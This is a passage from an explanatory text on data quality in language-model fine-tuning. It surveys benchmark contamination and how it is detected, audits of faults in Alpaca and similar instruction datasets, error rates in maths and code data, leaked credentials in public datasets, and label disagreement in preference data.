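Yang and colleagues proposed using a language model to make the final decision. For each test question, an embedding search retrieves the most similar training records, and GPT-4 then judges whether each one is the same question. They tested this method on pairs of questions from three subjects in MMLU, a broad multiple-choice benchmark. Half the pairs were true matches and half were random. The table gives the range of F1 scores across the three subjects. F1 combines the share of true matches found with the share of flagged pairs that were true matches, and a perfect score is 1.

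| Method | Exact copies | Reworded in English | Translated into Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runs of 10 words | 0.82–1 | 0 | 0 |
| Embeddings, first model | 0.98–1 | 0.81–0.99 | 0–0.18 |
| Embeddings, multilingual model | 0.94–1 | 0.11–0.99 | 0.94–1 |
| Embeddings, then GPT-4 | 1 | 0.94–0.97 | 0.95–0.99 |

The zeros for n-grams exaggerate the method's weakness. The researchers had the model redo any rewording that an overlap check still caught, so the test pairs were ones that such checks miss. Random pairs are also easy to reject. In a real dataset, the judge mostly receives near misses, because the embedding search selects pairs for their similarity.

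Spiesberger and colleagues report error rates for that harder task. They searched Olmo 3's training data for records that would teach a model to solve a given test problem, and compared a Gemini model's judgements with their own on 190 pairs. The Gemini model identified at least 96% of the pairs that they considered equivalent. When one problem was only part of the other, it missed 30.4% of the matches for CodeForces, a competitive programming benchmark, and 16.5% for MBPP, a set of simple Python tasks. It also wrongly flagged up to 5.5% of the pairs that didn't match. At that rate, 1,000 pairs with only 10 real matches could produce about 54 false alarms, so the researchers had a stronger model review the flagged pairs.

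They found at least one match for 76% of the CodeForces problems and for every MBPP problem. They also ran these matches through filters that several AI companies and the Olmo team have described, and no single filter removed more than 6.5% of them. This probably understates how well the filters work, because the Olmo team had already filtered some of the data, so the remaining matches were more likely to be the kind that filters miss. The definition of a match is also broad. One MBPP task is to flatten a nested list, and its match in the training data is another function that does the same. Nearly any collection of Python code would contain such a function, so finding a match for every MBPP problem doesn't show that the whole benchmark leaked.

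### Following contamination through the lineage graph

The lineage graph described earlier is an easier place to start than comparing records. If a benchmark appears among a dataset's sources, or among the sources of those sources, the dataset may contain test questions. The graph can't show how many questions ended up in the dataset, and it misses both undisclosed sources and questions that a teacher model reproduced. It can also raise false suspicions. MATH and GSM8K each have an official training set as well as a test set, so an arrow from either usually reflects legitimate use of the training set.

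Li and colleagues therefore followed the graph with a search for exact copies of test questions. They report contamination in 19 datasets across five benchmarks. Their table actually lists 19 pairings of a dataset with a benchmark, and these cover 15 different datasets. Here are some of the largest and most instructive:

| Dataset | Benchmark | Test questions found | Share of benchmark | Documented route |
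|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-OR1-RL-Data | Omni-MATH | 4,265 of 4,406 | 96.80% | Direct, and through DeepScaleR-Preview |
| DeepScaleR-Preview | Omni-MATH | 3,502 of 4,406 | 79.48% | Direct |
| Big-Math-RL-Verified | Omni-MATH | 2,554 of 4,406 | 57.97% | Direct |
| Caco-1.3M | Omni-MATH | 1,672 of 4,406 | 37.95% | Inherited from the two datasets above |
| Open-Platypus | TheoremQA | 564 of 799 | 70.59% | Direct |
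| OpenHermes-2.5 | TheoremQA | 498 of 799 | 62.33% | Inherited from Open-Platypus |
| AM-Thinking-v1-Distilled | TheoremQA | 371 of 799 | 46.43% | Inherited from OpenHermes-2.5 |
| DeepCoder-Preview | LiveCodeBench | 89 of 101 | 88.12% | Direct |

The three TheoremQA rows follow the benchmark's questions from one dataset to the next. Some questions dropped out at each step, but nearly half of the benchmark was still in the third dataset. The LiveCodeBench row is striking because LiveCodeBench keeps adding new programming problems so that testers can use ones newer than a model's training data. This protection fails once someone packages a recent version as training data.

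The percentages are shares of the benchmark, not of the training data. Caco-1.3M contains 38% of Omni-MATH, but those 1,672 questions are only about 0.13% of its 1.3 million records if each appears once. A user who read 100 random records would have roughly a 12% chance of seeing at least one, and would still have to recognise it as a benchmark question.

Such a small part of a dataset can have a large effect on a score. If a share c of the test questions leaked, a model answers those correctly at rate m, and its true ability is t, then

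score = c × m + (1 − c) × t

Suppose a model has learned the leaked 38% of questions well enough to answer 95% of them correctly, and would get 40% right on questions it hadn't seen. Its score is 0.38 × 0.95 + 0.62 × 0.40, or about 61%, which is 21 points too high. The 95% is an assumption, and measured effects are often smaller.

Because Li and colleagues counted only exact copies, their figures are minimums. The graph also doesn't seem to account for every copy. Both documented routes from Omni-MATH to Fast-Math-R1-SFT pass through the Light-R1 data, yet Fast-Math-R1-SFT contains 214 of the test questions and the Light-R1 data only 122. At least 92 questions must have come from elsewhere, or have been in the Light-R1 data in a slightly different form that exact matching missed.

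The researchers recommend removing a benchmark's questions even from datasets whose makers don't plan to report results on it. This throws away good problems, but it protects downstream users who may not know they need to check.

### Cases that makers repaired

The most complete leak in the table by Li and colleagues is in the preference dataset UltraFeedback, which contained 811 of the 817 questions in TruthfulQA, a benchmark of questions that invite common misconceptions. TruthfulQA was one of UltraFeedback's direct sources. A model trained on UltraFeedback learned which answers GPT-4 rated highly for almost every question on the test. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) lists this among the best-known cases of contamination and notes that a search for shared runs of eight tokens was enough to find it.

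The Tülu 3 team used a cleaned subset of UltraFeedback with 41,635 prompts. It is smaller than the original both because of contamination and because the team removed the part that came from ShareGPT, whose legal status they doubted.

Their procedure for the rest of their data is one of the best documented:

1. They compared only the prompts, since developers often replace the answers with new ones.
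2. They applied the eight-token rule described above to each pair of a test question and a training record.
3. They considered a training dataset contaminated if its records matched more than 2% of the questions in any benchmark.
4. If the benchmark was one they were saving for the final evaluation, they dropped the whole dataset.
5. If it was one they used during development, they also dropped the dataset, unless this noticeably hurt the model. In that case they deleted only the matching records.

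Under the assumptions above (95% correct from memory, 40% otherwise), a leak at the 2% allowance would raise a score by 1.1 points, and several datasets could each leak a different 2%.

*Tulu 3* lists nine public datasets that matched more than 5% of a benchmark. The team published cleaned versions of five and left four out of their training data. These are some of the matches:

| Dataset | Benchmark | Share of benchmark matched | What the team did |
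|---|---|---|---|
| Evol-CodeAlpaca | HumanEval | 70.7% | Deleted matching records |
| WildChat, GPT-4 part | Do-Anything-Now | 54.0% | Deleted matching records |
| NuminaMath-TIR | MATH | 18.2% | Deleted matching records |
| Daring-Anteater | MATH | 30.7% | Left it out |
| ShareGPT | TruthfulQA | 19.1% | Left it out |

Do-Anything-Now is a set of prompts designed to make a model ignore its safety rules. Such prompts circulate widely, and WildChat is a log of real conversations, so the overlap between the two is unsurprising. A model trained on WildChat could score well on safety partly because it saw the test prompts during training.

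Cleaning NuminaMath-TIR removed roughly 8,200 records (11.3% of the dataset). These matched only about 900 of MATH's 5,000 test questions, or about nine records per matched question, which suggests that the dataset contained many near-copies of the same problems. Deleting only one copy of each would have left most of the contamination in place.

*Tulu 3* reports only small drops in the team's benchmark scores after several rounds of decontamination. The scores may have dropped partly because contamination no longer inflated them and partly because decontamination also removed useful training data.

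#### Preference data and RewardBench

The RewardBench benchmark tests whether a reward model scores the better of two answers to a prompt above the worse one. In 2024 its maintainers searched popular preference datasets for its prompts and told the datasets' creators what they had found.

*Skywork-Reward* (2024) reports that about 5,000 prompts from Magpie Ultra, a synthetic source in the Skywork preference dataset, might overlap with RewardBench. The developers released a second version with 77,000 pairs instead of 80,000, and their reward models scored higher after retraining on it. So the overlap hadn't been inflating the scores, or at least not by enough to outweigh any harm from the removed pairs. Many other reward models on the RewardBench leaderboard had also trained on data from the affected sources.

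Nvidia's preference dataset HelpSteer2 had a much smaller overlap. *HelpSteer2-Preference* (2024) reports that 42 of about 10,000 prompts shared a run of seven tokens with a RewardBench prompt, often only because both followed the same template. The paper adds that the answers in the two datasets came from different models, so a reward model couldn't simply memorise the verdicts. A shared prompt does reveal less when a model is tested on comparing two unfamiliar answers than when it has to answer the prompt itself. This argument wouldn't excuse UltraFeedback's overlap with TruthfulQA, which tests a model's own answers.

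### How much scores rise

The most alarming figures come from experiments with extreme concentrations of benchmark questions in the training data. In 2023, Yang and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 2 13B on reworded versions of whole test sets. Its score rose from 28.7% to 95.3% on GSM8K, and from 54.8% to 85.9% on MMLU after 16 passes through the reworded questions. This showed that leaked questions can inflate scores even when reworded, but few open datasets contain an entire benchmark in that concentration.

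Even with exact copies, the effect can be more moderate. *On The Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models* (2025) compares three ways of fine-tuning the same 7-billion-parameter Qwen model:

| Training data | Average score on six benchmarks |
|---|---|
| 15,000 clean records | 42.5% |
| 10,000 clean records plus three copies of all six benchmarks | 53.3% |
| 1.2 million clean records | 61.2% |

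Contamination added 10.8 points, but the model still got many of the questions it had seen three times wrong. Its score didn't change on AMC23, a set of competition problems that was one of the six benchmarks. A large amount of clean data helped more on average than contamination did.

Spiesberger and colleagues tried to simulate a realistic number of reworded benchmark questions in training data. They took half of MuSR, a benchmark of 250 reasoning puzzles, wrote four variants of each puzzle in that half, and mixed these 500 records into a fine-tuning set of 10,000. After ten passes through the data, three models scored 13 to 17 points higher on that half than models trained on clean data. They also scored 10 to 11 points higher on the other half, whose puzzles had no variants in the training data. The models had apparently learned how to solve this kind of puzzle, not just the answers.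 The higher scores would still mislead anyone who reads them as a measure of general reasoning, and no check that compares individual questions would find variants of the untouched half.

The dose may be less realistic than it sounds, because the researchers took it from MBPP, whose simple tasks have many matches, and applied it to MuSR, for which they found no matches in the Olmo post-training data. For one of the three models, part of the gap arose because the clean version got worse during training. The results also varied by benchmark. In separate experiments, variants of ZebraLogic puzzles barely helped, and one kind lowered scores by almost nine points.

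Other studies find that the effect of contamination fades with further training. In *Test Set Contamination of Generative Evaluations*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2026) trained small models from scratch on web text containing 0 to 3,162 copies of the MATH test set. Up to 10 copies barely changed the share of problems solved, but scores jumped at around 100. The gains shrank when the models trained on more fresh text, and vanished when the researchers reworded the questions or changed the numbers. *Train Once, Answer All* (2025) also reports that models can forget leaked questions during further training, although a measurable effect remained for questions that had appeared 144 times.

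These results are less reassuring for fine-tuning data than for web text. Both studies put the questions into pretraining data, where training on billions of later tokens can dilute their effect. Fine-tuning often repeats its data several times, and it comes so late that little or no further training follows in which the model could forget the questions.

Fine-tuning can also restore a benchmark advantage from contamination that seemed to have faded. In *The Impact of Post-training on Data Contamination*, Kocyigit and Yildirim (2026) added five copies of the GSM8K and MBPP test sets early in a long stretch of further pretraining. By the end, the contaminated models scored about the same as clean ones. After fine-tuning on clean data, the contaminated models again scored higher, mostly by two to four points. With SFT, the advantage was confined to the contaminated benchmarks, but with reinforcement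 learning, which rewards the model for correct answers, it extended partly to similar benchmarks that hadn't leaked. The reported error margins don't cover random variation between training runs, so the exact size of these small gaps is uncertain. When a dataset is judged by training a model on it, a clean dataset may therefore get credit for questions that the base model had already seen.

In *Contamination Inflates Scores but Rarely Reorders Large Language Model Leaderboards*, Xiao and Cheng (2026) examined whether contamination changes how models rank. They ranked 47 public models on the original questions of four benchmarks and again on paraphrases. The two rankings were nearly identical, with a correlation of 0.997, and no model moved by more than three places. To confirm that their method could detect contamination, they applied it to models that other researchers had deliberately fine-tuned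 on test questions. Leaked questions raised those models' accuracy by about 19 points in the standard setup and by 6 points when the models had seen them only once. Training on a benchmark's official training set had no such effect.

Contamination can leave a leaderboard's order unchanged if all the models have roughly the same amount of it. That's plausible for large models trained on much the same web data, but much less so when someone fine-tunes one base model on two datasets to compare them and only one dataset contains the test. In Xiao and Cheng's data, a model contaminated in the standard way fell 10 places on GSM8K when they switched to paraphrased questions, and one trained at a higher learning rate fell 17.

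A user who can't rule out contamination can compare their trained model's scores on the original questions and on reworded ones. Newly written questions are safer still, because the paraphrase test did not detect models that had trained on the paraphrases themselves. Only a comparison with new questions did.

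## Faults found in widely used instruction datasets

An instruction dataset with no benchmark questions can still contain many bad examples. An answer may be wrong, or an instruction may ask for something that a text model can't do. A model trained on these examples learns to imitate their faults. Preference datasets can also contain wrong labels, but those are harder to identify because competent judges often disagree about which response is better.

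### Kinds of fault

*DONKII* (Weber-Genzel, Litschko and colleagues, 2023) classifies faults in Alpaca and two older collections, P3 and Super-NaturalInstructions, which researchers made by turning existing language-processing datasets into instructions. Most of the examples below come from that paper. The logo request comes from *AlpaGasus* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2023), and the cut-off question from *Skywork Open Reasoner 1 Technical Report* (2025).

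| Fault | Dataset | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answer | Alpaca | The mean of 3, 4, 6, 10 and 11 is given as 6.4 (it is 6.8) |
| Flipped label | Super-NaturalInstructions | "Yes" to whether a sentence about the S&P 500 and one about the Nasdaq mean the same |
| Empty answer | Alpaca | A request to design a company logo, answered with a "no output" marker |
| Answer to a missing input | Alpaca | A summary of a newspaper article, when the prompt has only the web address |
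| Unclear instruction | Alpaca | A request to sort ten fruits into three categories, with no categories named |
| Cut-off text | STILL-3-Preview-RL-Data | "Which of the following numbers is equal to 33 million?", with no numbers following |
| Broken formatting | Super-NaturalInstructions | "I decide togotothe tidepool" |

The newspaper summary may do more harm than the empty answer, because it teaches a model to invent the contents of a page it can't open. Weber-Genzel and colleagues argue that a model should ask for the missing material.

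Some faults come from the teacher model. In Alpaca, the answer to a request for an advertising poster is "No output required." Answers collected from ChatGPT often include stock phrases such as "As an AI language model", and a model trained on enough of them may refuse harmless requests or claim that OpenAI made it. Volunteers have released versions of ShareGPT without such phrases, though deleting every refusal also removes the sensible ones.

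Near-duplicates can arise even within a single source. *Infinity Instruct* (Li, Du and colleagues, 2025) describes datasets whose makers used the same seed text to create both a question to answer and an exercise in writing that question. The two records look different but teach much the same content. The team cut 116.4 million collected instructions to 9.0 million, partly by thinning out such records and partly by dropping whole sources they considered unhelpful, so duplicates may not account for most of the 107 million removed.

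### Alpaca and its cleaned versions

Stanford released Alpaca in March 2023, and users began correcting it within weeks. In its README, Stanford acknowledges a slight error in the prompt that generated the data and points future users to a fix. Volunteers started AlpacaDataCleaned, a project that corrected records by hand and with pattern-matching rules. *CoachLM* (Liu, Tao and colleagues, 2023) reports that the project found problems such as empty answers and inconsistent formats, and that a model trained on the cleaned data performed better. At least one popular training script soon used a cleaned file by default.

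Weber-Genzel and colleagues looked at what the project had changed. They took 300 Alpaca records that no longer appeared in the cleaned version and paired each with the most similar cleaned record. Three of the researchers then compared the pairs without knowing which record came from which version. They agreed on 146 faulty records:

| Fault | Records |
|---|---|
| Noise, such as placeholder text or a repeated instruction | 77 |
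| Need for images, web access or other tools | 29 |
| Factual or arithmetic error | 14 |
| Other wrong or missing output | 13 |
| Too little information in the prompt | 13 |

More than half of the agreed faults were clutter, and only about a tenth were errors of fact or arithmetic. These figures cover only the changed records, so they don't give an error rate for Alpaca as a whole.

Liu and colleagues at Huawei recruited 17 professional language experts to review 6,000 randomly chosen Alpaca records. The experts first set aside 1,088. Nearly half of these, about 9% of the sample, were unusable because the instruction depended on missing content or on an image, video or sound. Other exclusions don't imply a fault. For example, the experts set aside a request for the chords of an E minor scale because it was outside their expertise.

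They then revised 2,301 of the remaining 4,912 records, or 46.8%. That is not an error rate either, because their instructions were to improve each record until it scored at least 95 out of 100 on a scale that also rewarded warmth and rich detail. The main changes to the answers were:

| Main change | Share of revised answers |
|---|---|
| Adding detail, explanation or reasoning | 43.7% |
| Rewriting for fluency, relevance or logic | 24.5% |
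| Improving layout or tone | 23.3% |
| Correcting facts, arithmetic or common sense | 6.7% |
| Other changes, including safety | 1.9% |

The corrections amount to about 154 answers, or 3% of those reviewed. The true error rate is probably higher, since the review counted each answer only under its main problem and language experts may miss technical mistakes. The review took 129 person-days, so checking all 52,000 records this way would have taken one person more than four years.

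#### The AlpaGasus experiment

Chen and colleagues asked ChatGPT to rate the accuracy of all 52,002 Alpaca answers from 0 to 5 and kept the 9,229 that scored at least 4.5. They used the same training script to fine-tune LLaMA models with 7 and 13 billion parameters on this subset, the full dataset and 9,000 randomly chosen records.

GPT-4 compared the models' answers to 730 prompts from four test sets, judging each pair in both orders to reduce position bias. The models trained on the filtered data did better than those trained on the full data on all four sets, and better than those trained on the random subset. Three people also compared the 13-billion-parameter models on 160 of the prompts. By majority vote, the filtered version won 63 times, tied 64 and lost 33.

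The benchmark results were much closer:

| Benchmark | 7B, full data | 7B, filtered | 13B, full data | 13B, filtered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BBH (difficult reasoning) | 33.01 | 33.76 | 38.67 | 38.92 |
| DROP (reading and arithmetic) | 25.87 | 26.03 | 33.84 | 34.40 |
| HumanEval (programming) | 11.69 | 12.20 | 15.74 | 15.86 |
| MMLU (broad knowledge) | 40.86 | 38.78 | 47.89 | 46.12 |

Chen and colleagues count filtering as an improvement on three of four benchmarks, but each gain is below one point. The half-point gain on HumanEval amounts to less than one of its 164 problems. The losses on MMLU are larger. The filter also removed 88% of the records that mentioned common programming languages, compared with 82% of all records, and the researchers attribute weaker results on coding prompts to this difference.

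Filtering cut training of the smaller model from 80 minutes to 14, and people preferred the resulting answers, but this doesn't show that the 42,773 discarded records were faulty. About 39,000 records scored at least 4.0, and a typical complaint about an answer at that level was that it could have been more detailed. In the same team's test on Dolly, ChatGPT gave a 4.0 to a list of seven Californian crops, which met the prompt's request for at least seven.

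ChatGPT also misjudged individual records. In one Alpaca record, the instruction is to classify a banana as animal or vegetable, and the answer is "Animal: No, it's a vegetable." ChatGPT read this as calling the banana an animal and gave it a 2, the same score it gave the record with the missing company logo. A list of drinks that included milkshakes twice scored 4.5 and stayed in the dataset. Such a filter can raise a dataset's average quality without ensuring that every remaining record is good.

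### Error rates in maths and code

Checkers should be able to measure error rates more reliably in mathematics and programming, because they can solve the problem again or run the code. But many teams publish the number of records they removed, which is not the same as an error rate.

*Self-Evolving Critique Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025) notes that the solutions in NuminaMath are not guaranteed to be correct. The team had a Qwen model solve the problems again with software tools and kept an answer only if its automatic score passed a threshold, which reduced 860,000 problems to 452,000. The 47% removed includes any problem the model couldn't solve convincingly, whether or not NuminaMath's answer was right. The new answers weren't fully reliable either. At one threshold the team tried, only about 75% were correct.

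The Skywork team had people inspect a few hundred questions from a pool that included NuminaMath-1.5. The reviewers checked whether each question was clear, complete, well formatted and free of distractions, but not whether the recorded answer was correct. One faulty question reads "Five spherical surfaces can divide space int parts." Another asks for σ₂(28) without defining the symbol. A number theorist would recognise this as the sum of the squares of 28's divisors, so whether the question is incomplete depends partly on the reader.

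Three papers come closer to measuring errors. *Enhancing LLM Metacognition via Cognitive Pairwise Training* (2026) audited a set of OpenMath problems, and *RREDCoT* (2026) examined open-rs, a mathematics compilation. *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (Zhu and Kang, 2026) corrected part of BIRD, a dataset that pairs ordinary-language questions with SQL database queries.

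| Dataset | Records checked | Judge | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenMath | All 38,272 that weren't multiple-choice | Apparently a language model | 11.7% removed, 0.40% mainly for wrong or missing solutions |
| open-rs | Number not stated | The researchers, by hand | An error rate of "15", presumably per cent |
| BIRD, training part | 600 chosen at random | One researcher corrected, a second verified, another settled disputes | 62% needed correction |

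The OpenMath audit shows why a removal rate can be misleading. The largest group of removed problems, 1,623, had answers written as ordinary sentences, which may be correct but are hard for software to compare with a model's answer. Another 987 were incomplete. Only 154 had a wrong or missing solution as their main fault, though this count could be too low if the auditor judged some answers without working them out.

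In open-rs, almost all of the easy-looking questions with a "Hard" label and no worked solution had wrong answers. Developers often measure difficulty by how often a model fails, and a model always appears to fail when the recorded answer is wrong, so selecting hard problems can greatly increase the share of wrong answers in a dataset. Suppose that 5% of a dataset's answers are wrong and a model solves 80% of the remaining problems. If a developer keeps only the problems that the model seems to get wrong, the share with wrong answers rises to 0.05 / (0.05 + 0.95 × 0.20), or about 21%.

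The BIRD figure is the best documented of the three, because the sample was random and a second person verified each correction. It is consistent with earlier studies that found errors in more than half of the records. But it shouldn't be applied to code data in general, because a database query can run without errors and still answer a slightly different question, and people can disagree about what a question means.

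The available figures for recent general-purpose datasets come from model ratings. *Fixing It in Post* (Djuhera, Kadhe and colleagues, 2025) used Llama-3.3-70B to rate the Tülu 3 SFT mixture and SmolTalk, a collection of about 1.1 million mostly multi-turn conversations. The model rated about 10% of the prompts as poor or very poor, usually because they were unclear or lacked context. Nobody verified those ratings record by record, and an unclear opening prompt isn't always a fault, since later turns often clarify it.

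#### How much wrong answers matter

Several experiments had suggested that wrong answers do little harm in reinforcement learning, where software rewards a model if its final answer matches the recorded one. Zhu and Kang checked the data behind one of them, a set of supposedly wrong answers to problems from the DeepScaleR dataset. Eight of the first 20 they read were right. Some problems had several valid answers but only one on record, and in other cases the software had rejected a correct answer because its format differed.

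Researchers used GPT-5 Pro, answer-matching software and manual checks to remove 16.4% of the records, then repeated the experiment. A Qwen model trained only on wrong answers scored 9% lower on a standard set of 500 mathematics problems than one trained on clean data. With 10% wrong answers, the score was 1.5% lower. Five models were 5% to 12% less accurate when trained on the uncorrected BIRD records than when trained on the corrected ones.

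*When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) reports more tolerance of wrong answers. Qwen models kept their gains in mathematics and science when up to 70% of the answers were wrong. At 50%, however, Llama got worse, and so did Qwen on graph problems. The researchers created the wrong answers by substituting the model's most common mistake. If the original answer key had gaps like those in DeepScaleR, some of these "mistakes" were correct, which could explain part of the tolerance.

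Moderate error rates therefore seem to reduce accuracy slightly in reinforcement learning, by an amount that depends on the model and the subject. The results don't apply directly to supervised fine-tuning, which trains the model to reproduce the text of the wrong answers.

### How faults come to light and why they persist

Users usually discover faults after release, when they read the data or notice that a model trained on it behaves oddly. They may report the problem in an issue thread (a public discussion attached to the repository), publish a corrected copy (a fork), or describe it in a paper.

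Super-NaturalInstructions has a public change history, which let Weber-Genzel and colleagues compare the first uploaded version of each task with the version after peer review. At least one answer had changed in 455 of 1,613 tasks. In 17 of those, all the annotators agreed that at least 90% of the changed records had contained an error. In collections like this, one bad template or reversed label can spoil a whole task, so reading a few records from every task is more useful than reading the same total number at random.

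Software can also help choose which records to read first. The researchers fine-tuned models on each dataset and recorded the probability the models gave to each token of the answers. They treated answers with a low average probability as suspicious. They scored the resulting ranking by average precision, where 100% means that every faulty record came ahead of every sound one.

| Dataset | Random order | Best result |
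|---|---|---|
| P3, with errors the researchers planted | 50.0% | 84.3% |
| Super-NaturalInstructions, real errors | 34.9% | 48.1% |
| Alpaca, real errors | 45.1% | 55.4% |

The method found planted errors fairly well, but on real ones it was only modestly better than chance.

A faulty dataset can stay in use after a corrected version is published. The training library documented on PyTorch's *alpaca_cleaned_dataset* page offers both the original Alpaca and the cleaned version. Researchers have a reason to keep using the original, because their results would otherwise not be comparable with earlier ones. To keep their comparison fair, Liu and colleagues kept 1,088 records in the training data that their experts had set aside.

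Later datasets also preserve old faults. *Long Is More for Alignment* (2024) describes Recycled-Alpaca, in which a stronger model such as ChatGPT improved each of Alpaca's 52,000 records, and another dataset that began with Alpaca's instructions and grew to 250,000 after four rounds of rewriting. Correcting Alpaca doesn't correct either dataset, so someone would have to find and fix the affected records in each. A search may miss rewritten records that no longer closely resemble the originals.

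#### Pinning a version

The opposite problem arises when an uploader corrects a dataset under the same name. Hugging Face stores each dataset with its change history and gives every saved version, or revision, an identifier. By default, its loading software fetches the current version. A user can request a particular one instead, which is called pinning:

`load_dataset("databricks/databricks-dolly-15k", revision="<identifier>")`

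Because Databricks later removed some faulty records from Dolly, a team that loaded it before the fix and one that loaded it after trained on different data. If both had published the revision identifier, a reader could see that the data differed and load the same files to repeat either experiment. An identifier also makes error reports precise by specifying the files that contained the fault.

A pinned dataset doesn't receive later corrections, so users should read the change log from time to time and move to a newer version deliberately. Pinning also fails if the owner deletes the repository, so it's worth keeping a copy where the licence allows it.

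### Leaked credentials and personal data

Some records contain passwords, access keys or other credentials that still work. Truffle Security, which sells tools for finding such leaks, scanned Hugging Face's public datasets in 2026. Ayrey, in *Scanning 7.6 Petabytes of Hugging Face Training Data for Secrets*, reports that 6,003 datasets contained a total of 221,303 different credentials that the services concerned still accepted when the team tested them.

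The scan covered about 187 million files in roughly 815,000 dataset repositories, and finished without problems on about 670,000 of the repositories. The software converted compressed and specialised files into text, searched the text for strings that looked like credentials, and tested those strings with the providers. The company has a commercial interest in alarming results, and it withheld the details that would let outsiders repeat the count. However, testing each credential makes the headline figure more reliable than a count of suspicious strings would be.

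The figures cover all kinds of datasets, not only fine-tuning data. Fewer than 1% of the repositories contained a live credential, and huge pretraining collections were the worst affected. The Stack, a collection of public code, and its forks had 51,571 keys, and the Allen Institute's Dolma family had 28,110. Many of the credentials probably protect little of value. The typical exposed MongoDB database held only 2.8 megabytes, and the names often suggested tutorials. Other credentials could do serious damage. An attacker with one of the 237 exposed Hugging Face tokens that allow changes to files could plant examples in a dataset that users trust.

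Leaked keys enter fine-tuning data mainly through chat logs. Someone pasted a key for Infura, a blockchain service, into a ChatGPT conversation. WildChat collected the conversation, and Ayrey's team found the key in 1,131 datasets. Another user pasted code containing a Brazilian lender's Amazon cloud key, which ended up in LMSYS-Chat-1M and about 18 copies. Deleting a key from the original log doesn't remove it from the copies, and an old pinned version may still contain it. The only lasting solution is for the key's owner, or the service that issued it, to revoke it.

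Hugging Face runs Truffle Security's scanner on new public uploads and emails the uploader when it finds a working credential. Ayrey writes that many people don't act on the warning. Anyone who merges chat logs or code can run a scanner before publishing or training, as can users of mixtures such as Tülu 3, which draws on WildChat.

Personal data is harder to find than credentials. The scan didn't measure how many names, addresses or medical details the chat logs contain, but the two leaks show that people paste private material into chatbots and that collectors don't remove all of it. Software can recognise most email addresses and phone numbers by their form, but it is much less likely to flag a letter submitted for translation in which a few ordinary details about a job, a town and an illness identify the writer. A user who samples a chat log for wrong answers should therefore also check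 the prompts for such passages, even if an automatic search has found none.

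## Label errors and disagreement in preference datasets

Wrong labels in preference datasets are hard to count because there is no reference answer for which of two polite replies is better. Published figures for Anthropic's HH-RLHF alone range from about 25% to 39%, but they measure different things.

### What flipped labels do to a reward model

Reward models turn the gap between two answers' scores into a probability with a formula that statisticians call the Bradley-Terry model. Shen, Sharma and Qin (2024), in *Towards Data-Centric RLHF*, write it in terms of log-odds:

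log(p / (1 − p)) = s₁ − s₂

Here p is the probability that a judge prefers answer 1, and s₁ and s₂ are the scores.

If 90% of judges prefer answer A to answer B but 25% of the labels are flipped at random, A wins in 0.9 × 0.75 + 0.1 × 0.25 = 70% of the records. The score gap that best fits the data falls from about 2.2 to 0.85. Random flips at rate f shrink a preference's distance from 50% by a factor of 1 − 2f, so a 25% flip rate halves the distance and a 50% rate removes all information about the preference from the labels.

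If everyone prefers response A to response B but 30% of the labels are randomly flipped, A wins 70% of the comparisons. A reward model trained on these labels still scores A higher, so random flips mostly make the model less confident without reversing its rankings. But error-free labels would produce the same 70% if 30% of people preferred B, so the win rate alone isn't enough to separate careless clicks from a real minority view.

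Label errors that tend to favor one kind of answer are worse than random ones. If judges tend to pick the longer answer whether or not it is better, their mistakes don't cancel out, and the reward model learns to reward length.

### How often judges agree

Three well-known projects have published agreement rates: OpenAI's InstructGPT, described in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022); Anthropic's HH-RLHF, described in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022); and *Safe RLHF* (2023), a method that separates helpfulness from safety.

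| Judges | Agreement |
|---|---|
| InstructGPT labelers who produced the training data | 72.6% |
| InstructGPT labelers who produced none of it | 77.3% |
| Anthropic researchers and HH-RLHF crowdworkers | about 63% |
| *Safe RLHF* crowdworkers, giving one overall verdict | 61.65% |

Two people choosing at random would agree half the time, so these rates are lower than they look.

Agreement rates also differ from accuracy rates. If every pair has one right answer and two judges err independently, each at rate e, they agree with probability (1 − e)² + e². On that assumption, 72.6% agreement means each judge is wrong about 16% of the time. The 63% agreement between Anthropic's researchers and crowdworkers means about 25% for each, or 37% for the crowdworkers if the researchers were always right. If some pairs have no right answer, these error rates don't mean much.

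Model judges can agree with people about as often as people agree with each other. Lianmin Zheng and colleagues, who developed the MT-Bench test in 2023, found that GPT-4 agreed with human judges on 85% of comparisons, excluding ties, while the humans agreed with one another on 81%.

*HumanAgencyBench* (2025) reports a larger gap in the model's favour. 468 online workers scored 900 single responses (not pairs), with about five assessments per response. Agreement between OpenAI's o3 model and the average human score was 0.583, where 1 is perfect agreement. The typical worker's agreement with the average of the other workers was only 0.320. The researchers read cases where o3 and the workers differed, and tended to agree with o3. They suggest that the workers may have lacked time or knowledge.

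A steady judge can agree with an average more easily than an erratic one can, because averaging removes individual quirks. Averaging doesn't remove mistakes that most of the workers share.

### Length, style and position

The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists two common biases in preference data. Longer answers look more helpful, and judges may prefer a fluent wrong answer to a hesitant right one.

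Anthropic's preference data has signs of both label errors and disagreement. Bai and colleagues told their crowdworkers that "lying isn't helpful" but didn't expect them to do much fact-checking, and the workers often preferred replies with web addresses that didn't work. On a test question about US presidential elections, the resulting reward models scored a detailed answer with the wrong number of electors much higher than one that admitted ignorance and suggested a web search. Researchers had written the wrong answer themselves, so it was unlike the model-written replies in the training data, but the mistake fits a preference for confident detail.

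Model judges have similar weaknesses. Zheng and colleagues padded answers with a reworded copy of their own lists, which added length but no information. GPT-3.5 preferred the padded version about 91% of the time and GPT-4 about 9%. When the researchers swapped the order of two deliberately similar answers, GPT-4 gave a consistent verdict only about 65% of the time. Those were 2023 models, so the rates don't apply to current judges, but datasets that models labelled that year still contain verdicts of that quality.

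Judging each pair in both orders exposes position bias, and comparing answers of similar length reduces length bias. Developers can avoid judges when a question has a checkable answer. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) warns that labels from model judges may introduce biases. Its benchmark uses 16,038 crowdsourced human preferences for general conversation and, for other tasks, sampled answers labelled as correct or incorrect. No such check exists for advice, tone or tact, which are among the main reasons to collect preferences.

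### What audits of HH-RLHF found

When Anthropic's crowdworkers chose between two replies, they also recorded how strong their preference was. Bai and colleagues dropped the choices with the weakest rating and treated all the others as equal. They spot-checked workers' writing rather than filtering workers by how well their labels agreed with other people's, because they believed that people who wrote well would also judge well.

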